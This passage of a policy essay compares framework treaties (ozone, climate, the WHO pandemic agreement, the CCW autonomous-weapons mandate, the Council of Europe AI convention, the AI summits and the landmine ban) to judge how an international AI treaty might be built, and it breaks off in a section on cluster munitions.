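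### From Vienna to Montreal

In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna to protect the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were destroying the layer. *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* committed the parties to take "appropriate measures" against activities that damage the layer and to cooperate on research and monitoring. It did not require them to make or use fewer CFCs, which disappointed many people at the time, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*.

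Negotiators had tried to agree on controls. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most CFC spray cans, as several of them had already done. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which it already had. Each side was proposing the rule that would require the least change from it. The two sides settled for a convention without controls and agreed to keep negotiating a CFC protocol.

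In September 1987, thirty months after the Vienna Convention, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It required industrial countries to freeze and then halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later revisions turned the cuts into a phase-out.

New evidence had made the problem look much more urgent. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. In June 1986, two research groups published papers linking these losses to chemicals and to clouds high above the pole, according to a chronology by the American university NJIT. Scientists had not yet settled the cause when governments signed. Only in November 1987 did a conference confirm that chlorine chemicals were mainly responsible, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

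Manufacturers were changing their position as well. In June 1986 they suggested that safe substitutes might be possible if the price was high enough. Few customers would pay that price while CFCs stayed cheap and legal, so a company with a substitute had a reason to want limits. In September an industry lobbying group accepted limits on the growth of CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would call for worldwide production limits. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international rules offered DuPont and a few others a better market in new chemicals. They also consider the ozone hole and the threat of US regulation important. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, observes that scholars often cite Montreal as one of the clearest examples of business influence on environmental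 talks.

Talks resumed in December 1986 after a break of 17 months. The United States first proposed a 95% cut, then retreated to 50% under pressure from some of its own senior officials. DuPont was still hesitant after Montreal, and in March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere too, the company said it would stop as substitutes became available.

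It is hard to say how much the Vienna Convention contributed to the Montreal Protocol. The convention did not enter into force until September 1988, a year after governments signed the protocol that was supposed to build on it, so its conference of the parties had not yet met when they signed. UNEP's *Vienna Convention Final Act* (1985) had left the secretariat's work to the UN Environment Programme in the meantime. The convention gave negotiators an agreed objective, joint research and a reason to meet again, but the pressure to agree on cuts came mostly from the ozone hole and the chemical industry.

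### Climate: from negotiated targets to national pledges

Climate negotiators followed the ozone model. In the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, governments agreed to keep greenhouse gases below a dangerous level. Developed countries said they would aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000, but the United States would not accept a binding target. In 1995 the parties decided this was not enough and gave negotiators a mandate to set binding targets for developed countries without adding duties for developing ones.

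The result was the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, in which developed countries agreed to cut their combined emissions to an average of about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. The mandate that made the protocol possible also kept the United States out, because it exempted developing countries from targets. Five months before the conference, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that set targets for developed countries alone. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it.

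The Kyoto Protocol was itself unfinished, because governments had set its emissions targets before deciding how far a country could meet them by buying emission credits abroad or counting the carbon its forests absorb. They gave themselves until a conference in The Hague in November 2000 to settle these rules. The European Union and a group led by the United States could not agree there on how much credit to allow for forests. The conference's president, the Dutch minister Jan Pronk, suspended the session instead of closing it so that delegates could resume under the same mandate.

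They did so in Bonn in July 2001, although by then President George W. Bush had rejected Kyoto. His decision made the remaining governments keener to save the protocol, but it also gave some of them more bargaining power. Kyoto could take effect only if countries responsible for 55% of developed-country carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 ratified it. The United States accounted for about 36%, so other countries with little more than 9% could have blocked it by not ratifying. In Bonn, Japan and Canada obtained generous forest allowances. The suspension had saved the talks, but the resulting deal was weaker than the one the Europeans had refused to dilute in The Hague. Kyoto entered into force in 2005.

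Governments then aimed to agree on a broader successor in Copenhagen in December 2009. China and India would not accept emission caps set by treaty, and the United States would not accept caps that left China out. On the last night, a small group of leaders wrote a short accord under which each country would list its own target. Several governments, including Venezuela's and Bolivia's, objected to the text and the way the group had written it. Because the conference worked by consensus, it could not adopt the accord and only "took note" of it, which gave it no formal standing. A year later in Cancun, the parties adopted most of the accord's content in official decisions, over Bolivia's objection, and recorded the national pledges.

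The Paris Agreement of 2015 made national pledges the permanent method. Every party must submit a target of its own choosing, report on its progress and submit a new target every five years, but missing a target is not in itself a breach of the treaty. These terms let nearly every country join, including China and India. They also let President Obama join without a Senate vote, although the United States has since left the agreement twice under President Trump.

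The climate treaties therefore grew broader over time, but their central duty grew weaker. Kyoto's targets were binding but covered only part of the world, and governments were so slow to agree to an extension that it took legal effect on the last day of the period it covered. The Paris Agreement relies on governments choosing to raise their own targets after a collective review every five years, with the next due in 2028. News.at's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten* reports that countries with large fossil-fuel industries, among them Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and China, have tried to delay the UN climate panel's next reports, which are meant to provide evidence for that review.

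### The Pandemic Agreement, adopted but not open for signature

The most recent case, the WHO pandemic treaty, combines a broad first text with a safeguard against settling for it. WHO members began negotiating the treaty after COVID-19 and had not reached consensus by their deadline of May 2024. A WHO draft from that month has many passages in brackets and records the principle that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, the same rule that had held up the Doha Round.

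A year later members moved away from that rule. In the resolution that adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, they left the most disputed subject to an annex and set up a working group to write it (WHO (2025)). The annex is to create a system, called pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), for sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, along with the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

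The main text already requires each participating manufacturer to give WHO rapid access to a share of its output in a pandemic emergency, with a target of 20%. At least 10% of output must be donated, and the rest of the share must be available at affordable prices. But the annex still has to define "participating manufacturer", so nobody knows yet which companies the 20% target applies to.

States can't sign the WHO pandemic agreement until the World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of member governments, has adopted the annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. After that, the agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect. This condition protects developing countries, which would otherwise risk accepting duties to share pathogens now and waiting for the benefits. But the dispute over the annex is also holding up the rest of the treaty, including provisions on research, supply chains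 and local production. If a pandemic began now, governments would have no duties under the agreement, only the resolution's request that they follow it voluntarily.

The working group missed its May 2026 deadline, and members agreed to extend the target to May 2027 (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026)). One dispute is over whether to allow anonymous access to genetic sequences, as developed countries want. A company that downloads a sequence anonymously is hard to hold to any duty to share its vaccine (Hindustan Times, *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*). African governments have proposed that countries or regions keep control of pathogen samples and data. A manufacturer would have to accept their access terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using either (Cullinan (2026), *Seasoned French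 Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). In September 2026 negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, and some delegations saw no reason to hurry when so much was at stake (Ramakrishnan (2026), *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

The latest session ended on 13 November 2026 without an annex. Members reaffirmed the May 2027 target, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), and have scheduled three more sessions for January, February and March. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that one of the chairs spoke of "significant progress" on both access and benefits. WHO's leaders and chairs had also announced "real progress" in May and "meaningful progress" in July, so such statements are weak evidence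 that a deal is close.

WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, has urged negotiators to agree on a system that works and improve it later, which is the usual argument for a framework. Algeria, speaking for the African group, raised the usual objection, replying in effect that access and benefits must start together. The group's members have little reason to trust that postponed benefits will arrive.

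### Do first texts lead to fuller ones?

The years in the table run from the adoption of each first text. The table includes two lesser-known protocols, one on sharing the benefits of genetic resources and one on tobacco smuggling.

| First text | What governments postponed | Years until they agreed on it | Years until it took effect | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1985 | Cuts in CFCs | 2.5 | 3.8 | Binding cuts, later a phase-out |
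| Climate, 1992 | Binding emission targets (Kyoto) | 5.6 | 12.8 | Targets for developed countries, without the United States |
| Climate, 1992 | Action by nearly all countries (Paris) | 23.6 | 24.5 | Binding duty to submit pledges, but each country chooses its own |
| Biodiversity, 1992 | Detailed rules on sharing benefits from genetic resources (Nagoya) | 18.4 | 22.4 | Binding rules for the countries that joined |
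| Tobacco, 2003 | Detailed rules against smuggling | 9.5 | 15.3 | Binding rules, with 71 parties by late 2025 against about 180 in the convention |
| Pandemics, 2025 | Sharing of pathogens and benefits | None after 1.5 | Not in force | Talks continue, target May 2027 |

In every completed case, governments eventually negotiated something more specific than the first text, but the duties took effect within a decade only in the ozone case. Nagoya is a bad sign for the pandemic talks, because governments spent 18 years on a similar argument about what a country should receive when others profit from its genetic material. But the pandemic negotiators have a narrower subject, and their treaty can't take effect without the annex they are negotiating.

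These cases can't show how often the method works, because frameworks that led nowhere attract less attention than treaties that became important. Suppose 30 of every 100 frameworks lead to effective protocols, and half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures become well known. A reader would then know of 15 successes and 7 failures, and would put the success rate at 68% instead of 30%. The bias may not always favour success, since climate change would be famous however badly its treaties had done. Less prominent treaties have also had mixed results. A 1979 convention on air pollution across borders has gained eight protocols, while the 1999 protocol on liability for hazardous waste has too few ratifications to take effect.

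Even a complete list of frameworks would not show whether signing a framework first helps or delays agreement on duties. States whose interests are already close can agree on a framework and then quickly on a protocol, but they might have agreed on the duties without a framework. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whom Villalobos and Maas cite, argues that states choose a framework because they are already deadlocked, so a long wait for the protocol may reflect a difficult dispute rather than a bad method.

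A framework can also take the place of stronger duties. Governments may treat its minimum as all they need to do, and voters may think the treaty has dealt with the problem, as many did after the 1963 test ban. Villalobos and Maas cite research that attributes late emission cuts at least partly to the climate convention's lack of concrete duties. But nobody knows whether the United States would have accepted binding targets in 1992 without the option of a framework. Its refusal to join the Kyoto Protocol, adopted five years later, suggests that it would not. In that case, the framework displaced few stronger duties and gave other governments a forum for further talks.

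The ozone case succeeded because the parties' interests changed after the first agreement. Producers could profit from complying, and new evidence made delay harder to defend. Interests did not shift in the same way during the climate convention's first two decades, when replacing fossil fuels was expensive and the companies selling them had little to gain from a switch. A framework seems most useful when its members can expect their interests to change and can help bring that about, for instance through joint research.

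### A framework convention for AI

Villalobos and Maas argue that a framework convention may be the only practical route to a general AI treaty. Without one, they expect rival agreements. The United States and its allies might write light rules on model safety, while China might lead developing countries into another treaty with stronger promises to share the benefits of AI. Both groups could instead join a single framework that mentions safety and benefit sharing in general terms, and both could then take part in later talks on each subject.

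Supporters of signing a framework first also point to uncertainty about AI's effects. Regulators of a new technology face what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, they know too little about its effects to write good rules, and by the time they know more, the technology is hard to change. States rarely manage to amend large treaties, so a detailed AI treaty written in a hurry could lock in bad rules for decades. With a framework, governments could wait for better evidence before writing each protocol.

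Villalobos and Maas don't think the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI can serve as a framework that states sign first and add duties to later. It has exceptions for national security, defence and work on systems before release, and it leaves gaps in its coverage of private companies. Outside states need the unanimous consent of its members to join.

Villalobos and Maas set out the objection that an AI framework would be slow and empty. Protocols to the climate and biodiversity conventions entered into force 10 to 22 years after the conventions themselves did. AI may cause harm sooner than climate change, or harm that is harder to repair. Some states would ratify the vague parent treaty but refuse the protocols, and the treaty's existence could create the illusion that the world was regulating AI.

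They propose a hybrid in which the first text contains specific duties, and some way to verify them, where states already agree. It should also list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and reward compliance with access to markets or to the benefits of AI. If full verification is politically impossible, governments could begin with a basic system and let the conference of the parties develop it without waiting for a protocol.

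It is hard to find duties on which states already agree. Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions in which all members supported "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but governments can endorse those words without agreeing on what a developer must do. One prohibition Villalobos and Maas suggest covers highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. AI companies now compete to sell agents that can carry out long tasks, so such a ban would meet more resistance today than when it was suggested. Verification is no easier while China refuses to admit inspectors.

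Deadlines have a poor record too. Climate negotiators missed theirs in The Hague and Copenhagen, and the pandemic working group missed one in 2026. A treaty can oblige governments to negotiate by a certain date but not to agree. Deadlines did bring negotiators back after each failure, so a list of required protocols is still worth having.

Economic incentives are the more promising part of the answer because they could change what states want. The Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with countries outside it helped do this for ozone. DuPont's position would be harder to reproduce for AI, because DuPont could replace CFCs with another product and profit from the change, while a developer that accepts a limit on its most capable systems has no obvious substitute to sell. Better safety methods could be a partial substitute if they let companies sell the same abilities with less risk. A framework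 could support research on such methods, as the Vienna Convention supported research on ozone, but that would do little to sway a government that wants the most capable system for military use.

The most realistic hybrid would start with incident notices and exchanges of evaluation methods, and leave limits on training and reports of large training runs to later protocols. The treaty would be modest, and its value would depend heavily on whether members used the time before those protocols to learn how to check one another's data centres.

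Drafters would also have to decide whether to bar signing until the parties have agreed on access to AI, much as the Pandemic Agreement bars signing until its outstanding annex is adopted. If the framework left access to a later protocol, smaller countries could point to the 18 years between the Convention on Biological Diversity and its Nagoya Protocol, and refuse to sign. If nobody could sign until access was settled, incident reporting would be delayed by talks over a far more expensive commitment. Drafters could avoid both problems by including limited terms on incident reporting and access in the first text. For example, every member might have to report serious incidents and in return receive other members' warnings, along with testing tools and training for its own regulators.

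## What is lost when wording is weakened to keep every state in?

States that sign a framework agreement openly postpone the hardest duties. In talks run by consensus, negotiators can reach a similar result by replacing each phrase that some state refuses. This happened in Geneva in November 2026, at the five-yearly Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention's 128 parties had to decide whether to start writing a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once switched on. They agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years.

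### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW is itself a framework, with protocols that each deal with one kind of weapon or hazard, such as mines or blinding lasers. Government experts have led the work on autonomous weapons since 2017, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. By September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, about 55% of its membership, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

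In October, 163 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China was one of nine that abstained, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union, take part in the debate. Delegates spent much of the week in closed informal sessions. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened there. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The table follows his account of the wording, and the last column explains what each version would have meant.

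| When | Main wording | Legal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a binding protocol by 2028 | States would write a treaty |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments", all in brackets | A treaty and a further discussion both remain possible |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | Still a treaty, but with few new rules |
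| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" | A treaty is the expected form |
| Later that night | An instrument with binding and non-binding "elements" | Some binding content, but no expected form |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Limits on weapons, possibly voluntary ones |
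| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Neither the content nor the legal force is settled |

Codifying existing law means writing rules that already bind states into a treaty. This can be useful when those rules are general. For example, the laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but they contain no detailed instructions for a machine that chooses its own targets. A codifying protocol could supply those instructions, but it would be much less likely to ban a weapon that a military already owns.

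The "presumption of a protocol" mattered because of the consensus rule. If the mandate had included that phrase, an opponent could still have blocked the finished text, but could not have made it voluntary unless the others agreed. Without it, treaty supporters need everyone's consent to the legal form as well as to the rules.

The deletion at 3:30 removed the last description of what the instrument should contain, so the experts could now fulfil their mandate with a guide to good practice. Russia had refused words very close to the convention's own full title, which refers to "prohibitions or restrictions" on certain weapons.

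Changing "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably did less harm than it seems, because in diplomatic usage to elaborate a text is to draft it. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty in December 2024. But the cybercrime mandate called for a convention, whereas the CCW mandate calls only for an instrument. The verb also suited both sides in Geneva, because supporters could tell their capitals that drafting would begin and Russia could tell its own that it had not agreed to negotiate.

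### How far the other evidence supports this account

The beginning and end of Løvold's sequence are well supported. Jovem Pan's *Países abrem caminho para acordo global sobre a regulamentação de armas autônomas* reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some countries had opposed "negotiate" and eventually accepted "elaborate". HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that AFP journalists saw the draft for a framework protocol. The Associated Press confirmed the final verb and the 2028 date in Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Løvold is the only detailed source for the versions that appeared and were dropped overnight.

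He also describes the outcome a little more bleakly than the mandate warrants. The experts must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). So states postponed the question of legal force to a known date.

His headline blames both Russia and the United States. The American position was restrictive. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Agenda on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Washington had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. But diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and said the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively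 opposing a process focused on negotiations.

Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, answered that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were standing behind Russia. Both men may be right. A government that dislikes a text can avoid criticism by staying silent if it expects another to object. Under a consensus rule, outsiders therefore can't tell whether a draft had one opponent or ten. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding deal, but it also describes European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or willing to accept one. Kommersant counts Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the sceptics but does not mention France or Germany.

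Explaining Russia's position, Konstantin Vorontsov of the Russian Foreign Ministry told the conference that existing international law fully covers autonomous weapons and needs no updating. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the ministry's diplomatic academy, told Коммерсантъ that Moscow also feared a ban would catch highly automated systems already in service. He argued that states should first agree on what they were regulating.

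The argument about definitions had weakened by November. In September the expert group adopted a report by consensus. Oleg Postnikov, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, praised it in an Interfax interview for containing the first working definition of these weapons. A working definition may still need improvement before it can support a ban, but negotiators usually refine definitions while writing the rules, because how broad a definition should be depends on how strict the rules are.

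### Talks preserved, or a veto preserved?

The favourable reading is that states kept the main military powers in the talks and made the task more concrete. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The earlier mandates support her to some extent, because what the experts are asked to write has become more definite each time. In 2021 the parties told them to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (reproduced in United Nations (2022)). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (reproduced in United Nations (2025)). The 2026 mandate again uses the verb "elaborate", but the experts must now produce the instrument itself.

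Russia and the United States also conceded something on timing. Postnikov had wanted the experts to continue their discussion through the convention's next cycle, from 2027 to 2031, and the United States had proposed five years. Both accepted two years. Løvold's statement that they got what they had sought is therefore too strong, though the concession was small because states can miss the date without penalty.

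Critics see the same mandate as a way to preserve the veto. Any party can now block the text in the expert group, a recommendation that it be binding, or its adoption by the full membership. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, spoke of "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

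Campaigners have also long suspected that the delay is deliberate. When states agreed the previous mandate, Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) claimed that the mandate's length was meant to stop the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, from taking up the subject effectively. The campaign offered no direct evidence of that motive. A long mandate could still plausibly have that effect, because a government that wants to avoid a choice can always say that experts in Geneva are still working.

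A protocol binds only the states that join it, so even the strongest draft on the table would not have obliged Russia or the United States to give up a weapon. If Russia had let the text pass, the majority would have gained an agreed instruction to write binding rules, which willing states could then have adopted. They gave up that chance to keep the two powers in a discussion that might influence their conduct. The trade makes sense if those powers will accept some limit by 2028 that they would have rejected in 2026. Whether it makes sense also depends on the majority's other options. The chair of the expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had warned in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty elsewhere, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

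The dispute over observers also kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing convention, which Nakamitsu said was especially disappointing while conflicts and civilian casualties were increasing. The week before, two annual meetings on mines and on unexploded munitions had ended without even an agenda because of the same dispute, as Løvold reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026). For the states that wanted rules on autonomous weapons, keeping consensus thus meant losing work on weapons that already had rules, and weapons developers will meanwhile have two more years.

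Austria also warned during the expert talks that a poor definition, adopted only to reach consensus, could damage the discussion for decades. The American delegation replied that states needed quality as well as consensus and could have both, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Austria's concern applies most to wording that later treaties will copy. Unlike a vague mandate, which expires, a definition in an adopted text tends to become the starting point for the next text.

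### The Council of Europe and private companies

Negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI convention used a different method to keep reluctant states in, letting each state choose how strong one of its duties under the convention would be.

The dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States, which took part in the talks as an observer, wanted the treaty to apply only to public authorities and to leave coverage of companies to each government. The European Commission and many campaigners wanted it to cover companies too, since companies build most AI systems. Under the compromise in Article 3, the treaty's principles and duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a state must "address" the risks, either by applying the treaty's own rules to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".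 It must declare which it has chosen.

Two parties can therefore comply fully while giving people very different protection. One might require companies to assess how a hiring system affects job applicants' rights, and the other might rely on existing consumer law and voluntary codes.

The security exemptions are broader. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. Many of the uses of frontier AI that most worry rival governments fall into these two areas.

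Ten parties signed the convention on the opening day in September 2024, including the European Union, Britain, Israel and the United States. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in 2025. Signing alone does not oblige a government to carry out the convention. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

The American signature came in the last months of Joe Biden's presidency, and his successor takes a very different view of AI regulation. European negotiators may have made a concession for a signature that no later administration will follow with ratification. The concession would be hard to reverse, because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. The Kyoto rules also stayed weak after the governments that had demanded weaker terms lost interest in them.

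However, the option did less damage than weakening the rules for everyone would have. A government that wants strict rules for companies can still choose them, and the declarations show publicly which governments chose weaker ones. In the CCW, the final text is equally vague for everyone, and nobody outside the room has an official record of who insisted on which deletion.

### Four summits, more signatures

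The AI summits show how the number of signatures can grow while the commitments do not.

| Summit | Who signed | Content relevant to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Recognised a risk of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement; China did not | Ministers would work on defining thresholds for severe risks |
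| Paris, 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China and India, but not the United States or Britain | Mainly access, inclusion and sustainability, with little on severe risks |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 signatories, including the United States and China | Voluntary cooperation, with no specific limits on frontier systems |

In Seoul, ministers promised to work on risk thresholds, the most specific task they accepted there, but no set of thresholds was agreed in Paris. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi had their own reasons for widening the agenda, such as attracting investment and speaking for countries that lack access to AI, so the shift is only weak evidence that drafters deliberately gave up content to get signatures.

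Vaguer wording can't keep every state in when governments object to a text for opposite reasons. Britain refused to sign the Paris text partly because it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and enough on national security. The Trump administration objected to international regulation that might hold back American companies. Adding detail to satisfy Britain could have strengthened the American objection.

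### What a high rate of compliance can hide

A government that defends a weak text can point out that states will at least obey it. In the early 1990s, several scholars of international law observed that states comply with most treaties most of the time, even though violators face little punishment. They concluded that violations come mainly from unclear wording or a lack of administrative capacity. On this view, better reporting, technical help and procedures for settling disputes would do more good than sanctions.

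*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) challenges that conclusion by pointing to a selection problem. States choose which treaties to write, and they tend to write ones they can keep without much effort. High compliance may therefore show only that the treaties require little.

A treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If a country plans to build 18 missiles and signs a limit of 20, it will comply perfectly, but the treaty will have no depth. A limit of 10 with a cheating rate of one in four would have a worse compliance record but could still prevent more missiles. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers was shallow for the United States, which wasn't building new silos anyway.

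Depth also affects enforcement. A state saves more by cheating on a deeper treaty, and a simplified example shows how quickly the necessary punishment grows. Let *d* be the depth of an agreement between two states, from 0 (no restraint) to 1 (the level that is best for both together). Each gains 2*d* a year from the other's restraint and pays *d*² for its own. A state that cheats for a year before its partner notices saves *d*². If the partner then suspends cooperation for *L* years, the cheater loses (2*d* − *d*²)*L*. Ignoring discounting, cheating doesn't pay if

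*L* ≥ *d* / (2 − *d*).

At a depth of 0.1, a suspension of 19 days is long enough as a punishment. At 0.5 it must last four months, and at 1 it must last a year, about 19 times as long as at 0.1. States that succeed with a shallow treaty and no penalties therefore have little evidence that a deep treaty would work without them.

This criticism has limits. Depth depends on what states would have done without the treaty, which nobody can observe. In the missile example, the planned 18 might have grown to 30 without the limit. Shallow agreements can also be useful for reasons other than restraint, as incident notices are. The Vienna Convention on ozone was shallow, and a deep protocol followed. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom do rule out using the compliance rate alone as proof of success. That would be tempting with the AI summit declarations, because a government can hardly break them.

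### Signs of a useful weak text

A weak text is more useful if it sets a deadline and specifies a product that outsiders can recognise. At the Seoul summit, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the Paris summit nine months later. The promise was voluntary, and the companies decided what to put in the frameworks. Yet Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs shortly before the deadline, and anyone could see which companies had not published one. The promise required little change from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which already had such documents. The CCW mandate sets a deadline but defines the product poorly, so almost any document could count as the promised instrument.

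Reporting duties make it possible to measure later how much a treaty changed what governments do. Each party to the Council of Europe convention must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done, including about private companies. If the reports describe only laws that existed before the treaty, readers will know that the treaty changed little. None of the summit declarations requires comparable reports from governments.

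The weakest part of the CCW mandate is its decision rule. The cybercrime committee had to seek consensus but could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote if that failed. At its last session in 2024, Iran asked for votes to remove several provisions, including human rights safeguards, and lost each vote. The committee then approved the whole text without a vote. Because a vote was possible, a small minority could slow the talks but couldn't decide their outcome, and most governments had a reason to settle for terms they could accept. The autonomous weapons group has no such rule, and under the CCW's practice, creating one would require Russia's agreement. The group's chair could still publish each draft with the objections and the names of the states that made them, unless the parties forbid it. Governments would then know by 2028 how many of them oppose a treaty and which rules they oppose.

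## Can willing states go ahead without the holdouts?

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have two ways to avoid Russia's veto in the CCW, which agreed in November 2026 only to "elaborate" an instrument. They can take the subject to a forum that decides by vote, usually the UN General Assembly, or call their own conference and write a treaty with the states that attend. The Los Angeles Times lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as sponsors of the failed proposal to negotiate, so they would be likely hosts. Four of them (Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand) helped lead the talks that banned cluster munitions in 2008.

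Neither route binds a holdout, a state that refuses the terms on offer but whose participation matters. Going ahead is worthwhile only if the members' own restraint does enough good or their treaty changes what outsiders do.

### The landmine ban

In May 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened their rules on antipersonnel mines but did not ban the mines. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a full ban. Delegates wrote the treaty in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay for some duties. The other states refused, and the United States stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

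Thirty-five states remain outside the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the anti-landmine campaign's annual survey.

The political scientist Adam Bower argues that the treaty also created a social standard that changed the behaviour of outsiders, even major military powers. The American record partly supports him. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the United States made no new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and supplied none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. But it had stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the public campaign against mines may explain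 both the treaty and the American restraint.

US restraint on landmines also depended on who was president. In 2014 President Obama ended production of the mines and limited their use to the Korean peninsula, and in 2020 the Trump administration reversed this, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. President Biden restored the limits in 2022. In December 2025 a memo from the US Department of War (2025), formerly the Defense Department, removed all geographic limits and let regional commanders authorise mines. It kept a ban on mines that stay dangerous indefinitely and committed the department to following the CCW's mine protocol, which the United States has joined. The weaker rules that the United States had accepted by consensus therefore outlasted the limits closest to the Ottawa ban.

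Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition lists the United States as a "possible" recent user of landmines. The evidence quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) is about antivehicle mines in Iran, a type the landmine ban treaty does not cover.

The treaty has recently lost members too. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined. Ukraine, which could not legally withdraw during a war, said it was suspending the treaty instead, but the other members rejected this. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, more than a quarter of the number that members have destroyed, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to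 Syria* (2026). The treaty still has 162 members, including Lebanon, which joined in 2026, but the withdrawals show that a promise made in peacetime can become hard to keep for a state whose armed neighbour never made it.

### Cluster munitions and the arms trade

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In November 2006 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could not agree to negotiate limits on them, so Norway started separate talks. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted a ban. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan have not joined.

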